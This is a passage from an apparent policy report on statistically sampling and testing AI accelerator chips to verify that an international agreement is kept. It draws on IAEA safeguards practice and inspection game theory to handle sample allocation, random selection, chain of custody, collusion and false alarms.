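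The producer has to escape in both places, however, and the chance of that is about 0.32 × 0.31, or 10%. The inspector still has a 90% chance of catching it. The reason is easiest to see from the IAEA's formula. If model k has Nₖ chips, of which the inspector tests nₖ, and a violation confined to that model would take dₖ chips, then the chance of missing a full violation there is

β = (1 − nₖ/Nₖ)^dₖ

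A producer that commits half of its violation in that model alters half as many chips, so its chance of escaping detection there is β^½. If it commits the other half in the other model and the inspector has sized both samples for the same β, its overall chance of escaping detection is β^½ × β^½ = β. Any other split gives the same result because the exponents always add up to one.

With a fixed number of tests, the inspector does best to divide them so that β is the same for both models. If one model had a higher β, the producer would put the whole violation there, and the inspector would do better to move tests to that model. For small samples, equalizing β means making nₖ proportional to Nₖ/dₖ. Since dₖ is smaller for more powerful chips, this divides the tests according to each model's share of the total computing power. The standard chips have three quarters of the power here, so they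 get about three quarters of the tests.

It is tempting to divide the tests by the number of chips instead. The table compares the two ways of using 307 tests.

| Basis for dividing the tests | Standard chips tested | Fast chips tested | Detection if only standard chips are altered | Detection if the violation is split equally | Detection if only fast chips are altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
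| Number of chips | 276 | 31 | 94% | 84% | 61% |
| Computing power | 230 | 77 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the inspector divides the tests in proportion to the number of chips of each model, a producer that alters only fast chips has a 39% chance of escaping detection. The inspector could fix this by testing more chips in the same proportions, but would need about 770 tests in all. A simple random sample from the whole million chips has the same weakness.

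The producer's best strategy is to alter 0.75% of each model, or 6,750 standard chips and 750 fast ones. Every test then has a 0.75% chance of finding an altered chip, and 307 tests have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, however the inspector divides them between the models. So if the other side uses its best strategy, the inspector can't raise the chance of detection above about 90%, and the producer can't lower it.

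All of this assumes that the inspector treats one altered chip of either model as a detection. If the inspector instead required evidence of a serious violation within each model separately, the producer would benefit from splitting the violation between the models.

### What the IAEA found

The IAEA reaches the same rule in two ways in its statistical manual. It starts by setting the sample for each stratum as if the whole amount were missing from that stratum alone. In its example, a diverter wants 1,500 kilograms of uranium from a fuel plant with seven strata, and inspectors need 994 tests in all for a 95% chance of detection. The IAEA then works through three ways of splitting the theft. In one, the diverter takes 400 kilograms from the first stratum, 1,000 from the second and 100 from the sixth. The inspectors would miss the theft in the first stratum 45% of the time, in the second 14%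 and in the sixth 81%, but they would miss it in all three only 4.9% of the time. The other two splits give the diverter a slightly lower chance of escaping detection.

The manual then solves the problem as a game in which the diverter chooses which items to falsify and the inspector chooses the sample sizes that work best against the diverter's best choice. In the solution, each stratum's sample size is proportional to the amount of material in it. This gives 479 and 477 tests for the two largest strata, while the simpler method gives 470 and 475. The manual concludes that the two methods are equivalent in practice.

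The cost of a test does not affect the division once the inspector has fixed the detection probability. If testing a fast chip cost ten times as much as testing a standard one, an inspector who wanted a 90% detection probability would still need to test 77 fast chips, because testing fewer would make cheating on fast chips less likely to be detected. With a fixed budget, higher costs would lower the detection probability that the inspector could achieve for both models.

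An inspector who lacks the budget to test some stratum has to cover it in another way. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers this problem for satellites that might secretly carry nuclear warheads, using nearly the same formula as for chips. Some groups of orbits require a whole inspection platform for only a few targets. The paper calculates how many platforms other kinds of inspection could replace, starting with the platforms that have the fewest targets. This saves money, but it creates a refuge for cheating unless the other inspections cover the satellites that the platforms no longer visit.

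### When splitting a violation does pay

The result that splitting gains nothing has exceptions, which Bevill and colleagues found by calculating the worst case when a diverter can combine material from several strata. In their hypothetical enrichment plant, a diverter who takes everything from one stratum faces at least a 13.2% chance of detection. The best combination reduces this to 11.2%. In a second example, with four strata of plutonium, the minimum chance falls from 90.8% to 84.6%.

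The enrichment plant is an example of this. The diverter needs 75 kilograms of uranium-235, but a cylinder of enriched uranium holds only 60, so taking the full amount from this stratum means taking from two cylinders. Taking 59.8 kilograms requires only one, which has an 8.8% chance of being measured. The diverter can then take the remaining fifth from the depleted uranium, at a further risk of only 2.6%. Natural uranium has the lowest detection probability for a full theft, yet the diverter's best combination does not include it. An inspector who assessed each stratum separately might therefore strengthen checks on the wrong one.

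Whole items matter much less when a violation takes thousands of chips than when it takes two or three very powerful systems. Splitting could also help a producer whose usage meters undercount, because a slightly smaller undercount on each chip might fall below what a test can detect. In such cases the inspector has to search through the possible combinations. Bevill and colleagues first tried about 810,000 combinations for the enrichment plant, which took 15 seconds. Combining the strata in pairs and discarding inferior combinations gave the same answer in under 0.3 seconds. They suggest using such calculations to divide a fixed amount of inspection effort among the strata so that the worst case is as good as possible.

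### Production batches

The producer makes chips over a year, so it can also choose when to cheat. Suppose it makes the million chips in 12 equal monthly batches and the inspector can run 240 tests. Testing 20 chips from every batch gives a 91% chance of detection if the 10,000 altered chips are spread evenly over the year, and 92% if they are all in one month. The inspector can then treat months as strata, in the same way as chip models.

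Testing a few chips from every monthly batch is much better than testing many chips from only a few batches. If the inspector tested 240 chips from one randomly chosen month, it would almost certainly catch a producer that had put all its altered chips in that month, but it would have only a 1 in 12 chance of choosing the right month.

Timing the tests is easy if the chips stay within the inspector's reach. The inspector can draw a sample from the whole year's output in December, although monthly tests would reveal a violation sooner. Timing is harder when an inspection can reveal a violation only while the violation is happening. For example, inspectors might have to watch the production line, or each batch might leave for places they cannot visit. If they can make only a few visits, the producer can wait until they have used them all and then cheat.

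### Dresher's game of few inspections

The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied this problem as a game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes and extends. An inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side can violate the rules at most once, and sees each inspection after it happens. An inspection always reveals a violation in the same period, but never one from an earlier period.

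The smallest interesting case has two batches and one visit. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. These are the scores for each pair of choices in the first batch:

| | Producer complies in the first batch | Producer cheats in the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The payoffs in the left-hand column depend on what happens in the second batch. If the inspector has already used the visit, the producer can safely cheat in the second batch, so the inspector loses a point. If the inspector has waited, the producer knows that a visit to the second batch is coming and complies again.

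Suppose the inspector visits the first batch with probability p. The inspector's average score is −p if the producer complies at first, and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if the producer cheats at once. The two scores are equal, at −1/3, when p is one third. With a higher p, the producer would wait for the inspector to use up the visit, and with a lower p it would cheat immediately. The producer's best strategy is also to cheat in the first batch with probability one third. If both play this way, the inspector catches a violation one time in nine, the producer gets away with one four times in nine, and no violation occurs the other four times.

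Much of the inspector's difficulty arises because the producer sees the visit. If the inspector could check one of the two batches without revealing which, it could choose at random and average a score of 0 instead of −1/3. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish models with observable inspections from those with unobservable ones, such as remote surveillance. An inspector can get the benefit of an unobservable inspection by taking chips away from both batches and later testing those from one, without telling the producer which.

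With one visit and n batches, the inspector should visit each batch except the last with probability 1/(n + b), where b is the penalty for being caught divided by the reward for success. The remaining probability goes to the last batch. For 12 batches and a penalty equal to the reward, the probability is 1/13 for each of the first 11 batches and 2/13 for the last. A heavier penalty gives the inspector more reason to save the visit, because the producer is deterred for as long as a visit remains. If being caught only ends the game, with no further penalty, the inspector should choose each possible schedule of visits with equal probability.

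### Repeated violations

A producer might cheat in several batches, and the inspector would not know what had happened in those it did not visit. Von Stengel's extension allows for this by letting the violator make several attempts, each with its own reward, until an inspection catches one and the game ends. The last theft in a series might bring the largest reward, for example, because it completes the material for a bomb. For chips, the equivalent would be the batch that brings the total to 10,000.

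Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the producer intends or has already committed. With three batches and one visit, the inspector should visit the first batch with probability 1/4 whether the producer plans one violation or two, even though the producer's chance of cheating in that batch rises from 1/4 with one planned violation to 5/12 with two. The inspector can therefore follow the same plan all year without knowing whether the producer has already cheated.

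The proof requires the penalty for each attempt to be proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. Otherwise the optimal probability of a visit would depend on how many violations were still to come, which the inspector cannot know. This assumption is questionable for chips. A state caught altering its first 1,000 chips might face much the same sanctions as one caught altering its last 1,000, even if the last batch was worth far more to it.

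Real inspectors may also have reasons not to fix the number of visits in advance. Suppose an inspector has three visits for 12 monthly batches, and every schedule is equally likely. A producer can comply until it has counted three visits and then cheat without being caught. It gets this opportunity in three years out of four, whenever the schedule leaves out December. If the inspector instead decides separately each month, with a one in four chance of a visit, the producer can't use past visits to predict future ones, and it runs a 25% risk of being caught whenever it cheats. However, the inspector then needs enough staff for a year that happens to have six visits instead of three.

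### Testing more where the inspector is suspicious

So far the inspector has ignored any suspicion about where the producer is likely to cheat, but it seems natural to test more chips from a factory with a poor record. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) studies how to choose unequal inspection probabilities in security screening, where a few people or items may be dangerous. It assumes that the inspector knows the relevant probabilities when looking for the best strategy, and does not examine the effect of errors in them.

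A simple example suggests that the benefit can be small even when the suspicion is correct. Suppose two factories, A and B, each make 500,000 identical chips. The inspector has 230 tests and believes that if 10,000 chips are in violation, there is an 80% chance they are at A.

| Tests at A | Tests at B | Detection if the violation is at A | Detection if it is at B | Average if the 80% belief is right |
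|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 115 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 149 | 81 | 95% | 81% | 92% |
| 184 | 46 | 98% | 61% | 90% |

Dividing the tests in proportion to suspicion, as in the last row, gains nothing, because the extra tests at A add little to a chance of detection that is already high. The best division gains two percentage points. If the producer works out how the inspector is dividing the tests, it will move the violation to B, where the chance of detection is only 81% or 61%. The producer might also create harmless irregularities at A to draw the tests there.

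Suspicion is more useful when the producer cannot respond to it. If B lacked the equipment to make an alteration, the inspector could safely run fewer tests for that alteration at B. Secret intelligence about A could also justify extra tests there, as long as the number of tests did not reveal the intelligence. A sensible compromise is to keep enough tests in every stratum to reach the agreed detection probability and follow up suspicions only with spare tests. The producer then cannot gain by moving the violation, and the inspector loses little if the suspicion is wrong.

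### The weakest part of the whole regime

A producer can also cheat in ways that sampling would miss, for instance by building a secret factory or diverting chips after inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* extends the argument about weak spots to a whole verification regime. It divides verification into goals, such as checking that declared uses of chips are accurate and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator needs to get past only one and will choose the easiest, so the regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly the lowest chance for any single goal.

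Suppose that sampling has a 90% chance of revealing altered chips, but that the inspector has only a 30% chance of finding an equally serious violation at a secret factory. Doubling the number of chips tested would raise the 90% to 99%, but a producer that cheated at a secret factory would still have a 70% chance of escaping detection. The inspector would do better to spend the money looking for secret factories, for the same reason that it should move tests from standard chips to fast ones.

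This applies to separate goals, not to separate methods of achieving the same goal. If inspectors had two independent ways of finding a secret factory, each with a 30% chance of success, they would have a 51% chance of finding it, because the producer would have to escape both.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues state that the argument depends on the violator being rational, knowing roughly how likely each route is to fail, and having no practical reason to accept a greater risk. The last assumption is doubtful in this example, since a secret factory for advanced chips would be enormously expensive, and a producer without one might prefer to alter declared chips despite the 90% risk. Chip sampling can therefore be worthwhile even when it is not the weakest part of the regime.

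The argument also ignores violations that combine several routes. These may be easier or harder to detect, depending on the chance of detecting each part and on how those chances are related. If the chance of finding a secret factory grew with its output as a sample's chance of detection grows with the number of altered chips, splitting the violation equally between the two routes would raise the overall chance of detection from 30% to about 74%, so the producer would not split it. The producer might split it if inspectors could find only factories above a certain size, which is one more reason to plan the sample for fewer than 10,000 altered chips.

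## Selecting chips so that the producer cannot steer the sample

A sample of 230 chips gives a 90% chance of detection only if every chip that customers will use had a chance of being in it. A producer can evade the test by keeping altered chips out of the sample, and it may need to keep out only a few. If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 230 contains two or three of them on average, and three or fewer about 80% of the time. If the inspector allows up to three missing or damaged chips per sample, the producer can remove or damage the altered ones, and the chance of detection falls from 90% to about 20%.

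### Fixing the list before the draw

The producer first declares an identifier for every finished chip. It has to do this before anyone draws the sample, or it could delete selected chips that lack the feature from the list or give their identifiers to chips that have it. Publishing a hash of the list lets others confirm later that nobody edited it.

The most serious failure is an incomplete list, because an altered chip that isn't on it can't be selected, however large the sample or good the test. Evidence of an omission has to come from outside the list. In Baker's sketch of a treaty, instruments on chip-making machines record the machines' output, and inspectors look for undeclared purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the factory. If the machines processed enough wafers for 1,020,000 chips and the list has only 1,000,000, the producer has to account for the other 20,000.

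The list should also include faulty chips, because a producer could otherwise write off 10,000 working chips as scrap. Inspectors could then watch the rejects being destroyed.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

If the producer supplies the random numbers, it can keep drawing until it gets a sample with no altered chips. Each draw has a 10% chance of missing every altered chip, so ten draws give the producer about a 65% chance of getting such a sample. If the inspector alone supplies the numbers, the producer may suspect that the inspector is picking chips to learn commercial secrets.

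The two sides can generate a random number together. Each chooses a secret number and publishes a hash of it. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose at random, but whoever reveals last learns it before the other side does. A producer that could see the result, blame a technical fault and get one fresh draw would raise its chance of escaping detection from 10% to 19%. The producer should therefore reveal first, and inspectors should treat a refusal to reveal or a mismatched hash as a warning sign.

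*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on finding malicious changes in chips, suggests instead using a public randomness beacon, which publishes random numbers that anyone can verify. The producer registers the whole batch, and the beacon's next number determines which chips to test. Anyone with the list of registered chips can repeat the selection and confirm that the inspectors asked for the right ones.

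### Getting the right chip to the laboratory

Once the producer knows which chips the inspector wants, it may try to repair or replace them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a requested chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation. The deadline is mainly meant to show that the chip was in the right country, but it would also limit the time for tampering. Two days is far too short to manufacture a replacement chip, but long enough to relabel an existing one or reload approved firmware. Inspectors worried about firmware would therefore need to be beside the chip when they request it.

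The IAEA's practice with nuclear material is a useful model for the journey. The agency uses seals to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, the assurance that an item is still the same one and that nobody has interfered with it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, some seals monitor a loop of cable electronically and record every opening, while others are single-use and have unique markings. Inspectors examine the container as well as the seal, since someone could open the container elsewhere and leave the seal intact.

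When a seal on nuclear material is broken, the IAEA measures the material to check whether any is missing. Testing works less well for chips, because whoever opened the box might have replaced an altered chip with a sound one. Inspectors should therefore treat a chip with a broken seal as missing, even if it passes the test.

When the chip arrives, a matching serial number is weak evidence that it is the right one. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing equipment during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends checking stickers for tampering and confirming that the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch the chip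 on and have it prove its identity with a cryptographic key unique to that chip.

That check depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart consider key protection the main security issue for chips that attest to their location, because anyone who extracts the key can impersonate the chip. The producer might not need to extract it, since it could have kept a copy when it made the chip. The producer could then load an altered chip's key into a sound chip and send the sound chip to the laboratory. To prevent this, an independent party could install the keys. Inspectors could also photograph distinctive surface marks on each chip when they register it, so that a mismatch at the laboratory would reveal the swap.

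### Production lots

Factories process wafers in lots. If a lot has 25 wafers and each yields 60 large chips, the lot contains 1,500 chips, and the producer's million accelerators come from about 667 lots. A change to a mask or a manufacturing step affects every chip made with it, so altered chips are likely to come in groups.

Such a change may not need a large conspiracy. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider an attacker who replaces one standard cell in a finished design with another from the same library. One person with access to the files could do this, and normal production would carry the change into the chips. (Some of the replacements they studied were also practically indistinguishable in electron microscope images.)

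Seven altered lots would be enough for a violation of 10,000 chips. With a perfect test, the chance of detecting it depends heavily on how many lots the inspector samples:

| Sampling plan | Tests | Detection if seven whole lots are altered | Detection if 1% of every lot is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 chips from each of 20 lots | 240 | 19% | 91% |
| Random sample of all chips | 230 | 91% | 90% |
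| One chip from each of 230 lots | 230 | 95% | 90% |
| One chip from every lot | 667 | 100% | 99.9% |

If a whole lot is altered, testing one chip is enough to reveal it, and testing 11 more from the same lot adds nothing. Taking 12 chips from each of 20 lots means the inspector only has to open 20 boxes, but at 12 chips per lot, a 90% chance of detecting seven altered lots would require opening 187 lots and running 2,244 tests.

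Testing one chip from each of 230 randomly chosen lots is slightly more likely to detect altered chips than a simple random sample, because it never tests the same lot twice. The inspector should still plan for a 90% chance of detection, since the producer could scatter the altered chips by changing a few wafers in each lot. Falsifying the lot labels would not help the producer further, because it could at most spread the altered chips evenly across the labeled lots.

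Testing one chip from every lot takes almost three times as many tests but is certain to find even a single lot in which every chip is altered. A simple random sample of 667 chips would have only about a 63% chance of finding a violation that small.

### Choosing at the wafer, after packaging or in the data centre

Inspectors can select chips at several points between the factory and the customer. Each leaves something unchecked:

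| Point of selection | What inspectors can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer | The circuits on that wafer | Missing components, a weak enclosure, altered firmware or a later swap |
| After packaging | The complete device and its first firmware | Tampering in transit or by the owner, and later firmware changes |
| Data centre | The device as its owner keeps it | Chips that never reached a declared site, and misuse before the first inspection |

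Checking wafers may miss the governance feature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a guarantee processor could be part of another die (piece of silicon) or a standalone chiplet, a small die that shares a package with others. A chiplet would come from a different wafer, and perhaps a different factory, so inspectors would need to list and sample the guarantee processors separately.

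If inspectors can select chips at only one point, the best point is probably just after packaging, when the device is complete and the chips are still in one place. But someone could still tamper with a device after it passes, and Aarne and Petrie warn that the secure enclosure could not, at least at first, be considered perfectly tamper-proof. They would therefore also inspect randomly chosen devices at their owners' sites. Devices could log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain any gaps.

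### When the test destroys the chip

Dorschel and colleagues report that the non-destructive alternatives to detailed imaging either need X-rays from a particle accelerator or have limited resolution. The inspector therefore has to judge the chips in use only from chips the laboratory has destroyed. The inference is sound if the selection was random and nobody has changed the remaining chips since. To guard against tampering, inspectors could keep the batch under seal until the draw and then ship the remaining chips in tamper-evident packaging.

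Destructive testing also destroys evidence. If a laboratory reports an alteration and the producer denies it, neither can test the chip again. The workshop notes discuss stopping partway so that some of the chip remains as proof, but a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to use its key to show which chip it was. The notes also discuss watermarking the hardware and analyzing the chip in public, like a vote recount, but do not give a complete protocol. A partial remedy would be to confirm the chip's identity just before removing the first layer, with both sides present and each keeping a copy of every image.

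A laboratory might also be careless, or report a clean result without looking. To guard against this, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests mixing some deliberately altered chips into the batch. The producer would commit to a secret list of them beforehand and reveal it after the tests, so it could not pass off a real violation as one of the planted chips. However, the producer would have to make the planted chips, which would give it a legitimate reason to run an altered production line.

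### The oversight proposed for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie combine sampling with other uses of randomness to protect the guarantee-processor design, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Someone other than the manufacturer would run automated tests on every guarantee processor, and chips from each production line would go to randomly assigned testing facilities. One finished device in a thousand would then undergo more extensive testing. Customers would receive a random mixture of the remaining devices.

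Random assignment limits the damage one corrupt laboratory can do. Suppose five laboratories share the inspector's sample of 230 chips, and one of them always reports a clean result. If the producer can choose where each chip goes, it sends all the altered ones to that laboratory and escapes detection. With random assignment, about 184 chips go to honest laboratories, which have an 84% chance of finding an altered one.

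The fraction of sampled devices that laboratories image in full also matters. The one-in-a-thousand sample would contain 1,000 of a million devices, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that laboratories could limit the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, to a random subset. They don't say how large it should be. Imaging one in ten would cover only 100 devices, and even a perfect test needs 230, almost a quarter of the sample, for a 90% chance of detection.

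Assigning devices to customers at random may be the most useful part of the scheme. Suppose a customer working with the producer buys 100,000 accelerators and wants 10,000 altered. If the producer could direct the altered chips to that customer, it would have to alter only 1% of its output. With random allocation it would have to alter 10%, and just 22 tests would give the inspector a 90% chance of finding an altered chip. But random allocation offers no protection if one state controls all the customers, because every altered chip then reaches that state.

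Aarne and Petrie conclude that secretly altering even a small number of chips would be extremely difficult, because an attacker would have to defeat many safeguards. The attacker would have to compromise several machines without the overseers noticing, add the alteration to particular batches, and corrupt the random assignment so that those batches went to a laboratory it controlled. Even then, the attack would be discovered if the final sample included an altered chip and imaging revealed the change.

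The argument is persuasive if the cheater is a dishonest employee or a single firm. It is weaker if the cheater is the state where the factory is, which might pressure the staff, the laboratories and the people running the random assignment at once. Aarne and Petrie would place representatives of each major bloc in the factory, which should make this harder. They also recommend paying outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the system. The results would be better evidence of the system's security than the number of safeguards.

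### Baker's scheme and the IAEA's mailbox

Baker's scheme relies more on surprise. Inspectors would arrive at random times and at short notice, and name the identifiers of the chips they wanted to check for tampering.

An operator could try to avoid presenting a requested chip by claiming that it had left the day before. Baker would therefore require sites to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on, an idea taken from the IAEA's "mailbox declarations". *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes how these work at uranium enrichment plants. Each day, the operator records the state of the plant on a secure, tamper-resistant computer. Inspectors who arrive unexpectedly can compare the plant with that day's record. The operator also holds cylinders on site for an agreed time so that inspectors have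 enough to sample.

Longer holding times allow fewer visits. For a plant with a 50% detection target, Boyer and colleagues compared four schedules: 6 visits a year with a 32-day hold, 10 visits with a 20-day hold, 14 visits with a 14-day hold, and 18 visits with an 11-day hold. They favoured 10 to 14 visits as a compromise between the operator, which wants to ship its product, and the IAEA, which has to pay for the trips.

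The same compromise would be expensive for chips. A producer making a million accelerators a year and holding each for 14 days would have about 38,000 in storage, worth roughly $1.15 billion at the assumed price of $30,000 each. If the 14 visits fell on independently chosen days, a producer that made all its altered chips in four days would have about a 50% chance of shipping them all before inspectors arrived.

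A daily draw would avoid most of this. The producer would submit each day's list to the mailbox, and a public beacon would immediately select any chips to test. Those would go into a sealed locker while the rest were shipped. Every chip could be selected, and the producer would need to hold its output for only a few hours. For a sample of 230 a year, the inspector would take less than one chip a day on average. The locker would need close supervision, which the overseers in Aarne and Petrie's factory could provide.

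### Who would have to collude

The recall proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is reasonable when the suspect is a foreign buyer and the seller is honest. It would not work for a governance feature if the seller had altered the chips and the buyer knew. The workshop notes assume that manufacturers and operators may collude in this way, so they reject the simpler idea of having buyers purchase and test spare chips, since a colluding buyer would report that everything was fine.

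Baker plans for the possibility that a state and its companies are cheating together. Besides inspections, he would use video surveillance and human sources to detect tampering at declared sites, so conspirators would have to evade the cameras and keep everyone involved quiet. Aarne and Petrie also regard the participating states as the main potential attackers. Their scheme can still work if a factory or laboratory is dishonest, but it fails if the same party controls the factory, the random assignment and the laboratories.

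All these schemes need someone trustworthy to run the tests. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party verification authorities, but these might be hard to find if the agreement is between the two most powerful states and their allies. Aarne and Petrie also allow for each major participant to oversee production independently. Each side could then draw its own random sample of 230 chips and test it in its own laboratory. This would double the cost, but neither side would have to trust the other's finding that the chips were sound.

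## Responding to an alarm and limiting false ones

If a test wrongly flags 1% of sound chips, testing 230 chips from a fully compliant producer will raise at least one false alarm about 90% of the time. A producer with 10,000 altered chips would trigger an alarm about 99% of the time, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of cheating.

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole inspection, the test can wrongly flag only about 0.022% of sound chips, or one in 4,500. To be 95% confident that a test is this accurate, the inspector would have to try it on about 13,400 chips known to be sound and get no false alarms. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier for imaging, that trial would cost about $670 million.

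In its statistical manual, the IAEA treats the false alarm probability of its pass-or-fail checks as zero, reasoning that inspectors cannot find a defect where none exists. This is a fair approximation for nuclear material because the manual sets the threshold at four standard deviations. A sound item would exceed that by chance less than 7 times in 100,000, so testing 470 sound containers has only about a 3% chance of producing a false alarm. Chip tests have not reached that standard, and the imaging study described earlier flagged hundreds of unaltered cells.

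### Innocent causes

Some chips from an honest producer might also fail because ordinary manufacturing defects have disabled their governance features. If 0.1% of chips had such a defect, even a perfect test would find at least one faulty chip in about 21% of samples of 230.

Permitted design revisions can also cause false alarms. If a manufacturer corrects a design during production, every new chip will differ from an older reference chip in the same place, just as altered chips would. The producer should register each revision, and reviewers should approve it, before any of the new chips enter the population. Otherwise the producer could wait until inspectors found an alteration and then call it a revision.

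The laboratory can introduce errors too. Dust or uneven removal of a layer can make a correct circuit look wrong in an image. Handling can also damage a chip. Static electricity can destroy a circuit, and a hard knock might make the secure enclosure disable the chip.

### Telling a broken feature from a disabled one

The feature's design can make it easier to tell accidental faults from tampering. If the accelerator cannot run without the feature's permission, an accidental fault will usually stop the chip from working at all, so a chip that runs at full speed without a working feature is much more suspicious. If the feature is only a usage meter, an accidental fault can stop the counting while the chip keeps running, so a running chip with a stopped meter does not point to tampering in the same way.

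Inspectors could also look for these signs:

| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Damage on the chip | Unrelated circuits nearby have also failed | Only the governance feature has failed |
| Several failed chips | The faults are in different places | The same fault is in the same place |
| Firmware | The file is corrupted and fails its signature check | The file works and carries the producer's signature, but nobody approved it |
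| Factory records | Logs show a machine fault at the right time | Logs are missing, or someone ordered an unexplained change |
| Customers | Failed chips were going to many customers | Failed chips were going mostly to one |

None of these signs is conclusive. An accidental flaw in a mask repeats in the same place on every chip, and a careful cheat could imitate a common fault.

Ten thousand accelerators that run without a working feature are equally useful for prohibited training whether someone disabled the feature or it broke. The agreement could therefore require the producer to repair or destroy every such chip, whatever the cause, so that intent affects only the penalties.

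### Three ways to reduce false alarms

A stricter threshold works well if altered chips stand out clearly. Suppose an electrical test gives each chip a score, and an alteration shifts the score by four standard deviations. With a threshold that 1% of unaltered chips exceed, the test catches 95% of altered chips, and the inspector needs a sample of 241. If the threshold is raised until the whole inspection has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test catches only 65% of them, and the sample grows to about 356. If the alteration shifts the score by only three standard deviations, meeting the same 5% limit increases the sample from 306 to about 1,360.

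Retesting flagged chips usually takes less work. If two tests each wrongly flag 1% of sound chips, and their errors are independent, both will flag only one sound chip in 10,000. The false alarm probability for a sample of 230 falls from 90% to about 2.3%, and the inspector has to run the second test on only two or three chips. But an altered chip now has to fail both tests to be caught. If each test flags 90% of altered chips, and these results are also independent, both will flag 81%, and the inspector needs 284 chips for a 90% chance of detection.

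Repeating the same test may repeat the same error. If half of the false alarms came from a lasting property of the chip, such as an unregistered revision, a repeat would clear only the other half, and more than two thirds of inspections of compliant producers would still end in an alarm.

The second test must also be able to detect whatever the first one flagged. If an electrical test flags a hidden circuit change and the inspector follows up with a functional check, the altered chip may pass and go back to the producer. Imaging would be a better follow-up.

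The third remedy is an acceptance number, which is the number of failures the inspector tolerates before raising an alarm, at the price of a larger sample. The table assumes that the test catches every altered chip and that the inspector wants a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 of them:

| Failures tolerated | Chips tested | False alarm probability if 0.1% of sound chips fail | False alarm probability if 1% of sound chips fail |
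|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 21% | 90% |
| 1 | 388 | 5.8% | 90% |
| 2 | 531 | 1.7% | 90% |

Tolerating one failure works well when sound chips fail much less often than altered chips appear in the sample. It doesn't help in the last column, where both rates are 1%. The inspector would then have to distinguish a producer whose chips fail 1% of the time from one whose chips fail 2% of the time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, that would take about 1,250 tests, with up to 18 failures tolerated.

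An acceptance number is reasonable for ordinary breakage, but inspectors should not apply it to confirmed alterations. One chip is enough for an alarm if imaging shows that someone rerouted a circuit to bypass the lock.

### How the IAEA follows up a discrepancy

*Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981) points out that the term "false alarm" covers very different errors. At the lowest level, an inspector gets an odd result for one group of items and makes an unnecessary extra check. At the highest, the IAEA's Board of Governors wrongly reports to all IAEA members and the United Nations that a state has diverted nuclear material. Many decisions fall between these two, and each can have its own acceptable error rate.

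In Mullen and Reardon's model of uranium fuel plants, an alarm only starts an investigation. They considered false alarm probabilities between 1% and 10% for a year's inspections and found that the choice had little effect on costs or detection. This was partly because systematic measurement errors already limited what the inspectors could detect, so the result may not apply to chips.

The IAEA's manual likewise separates a few principal tests from many supplemental ones. With so many tests, some will be positive by chance. The IAEA therefore controls the combined false alarm probability of the principal tests and uses the others to check assumptions and trace causes. A chip inspector could do the same by announcing in advance which results would count as an alarm.

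According to the manual, IAEA inspectors who find a defective item have several options. They can check every item in the stratum, though this is generally impossible, or let the operator improve its data and inspect again soon afterwards. The most likely response is to estimate the errors' total effect across the plant. In one example, inspectors find 16 calculation mistakes in a uranium plant's records. Extrapolated to all the records, the mistakes amount to 212 kilograms in the direction that would help a diverter, with an uncertainty of 368 kilograms. According to the manual, there is therefore no reason to think their net effect differs from zero.

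According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency usually tells the state within 60 days of an inspection what discrepancies it found and whether they have been resolved. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, the agency may conclude that declared material is missing. It classifies the most serious problems as possible anomalies, and these include denying inspectors access and tampering with their equipment, so a state cannot end an investigation by obstructing it. Internal committees review the agency's evaluation of each state, and the Director General reports the findings and conclusions to the Board every year.

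### A comparable sequence for chips

An agreement on chips could use a similar sequence, in which each step needs stronger evidence than the one before:

1. Inspectors check the chip's identity, look for damage and consult the list of approved revisions. They repeat the test on different equipment and place the chip's production lot on hold, without accusing anyone.
2. If the chip fails again, a laboratory examines it with a more accurate test while both sides watch. Each side keeps a copy of the data.
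3. A second laboratory analyses the same data and tests retained samples. These are extra chips that inspectors took from the same lot when they drew the original sample and stored under both sides' seals. The laboratory receives them mixed with chips known to be sound and does not know which are which.
4. The producer has a fixed time to explain the failure and hand over the relevant factory records. Inspectors meanwhile draw a larger sample to find out how many other chips have the same fault.
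5. Inspectors report every alarm to the parties, including those they have resolved. Unresolved cases go to the agreement's governing body, and a refusal to cooperate counts as unresolved.

Retained samples are less useful for chips than for materials such as uranium powder, which inspectors can divide and test twice. Five retained chips have about a 97% chance of including an altered one if half of the lot is altered, but only about a 5% chance if 1% is altered. Finding an altered chip among the five would support the alarm, but finding none would not disprove it.

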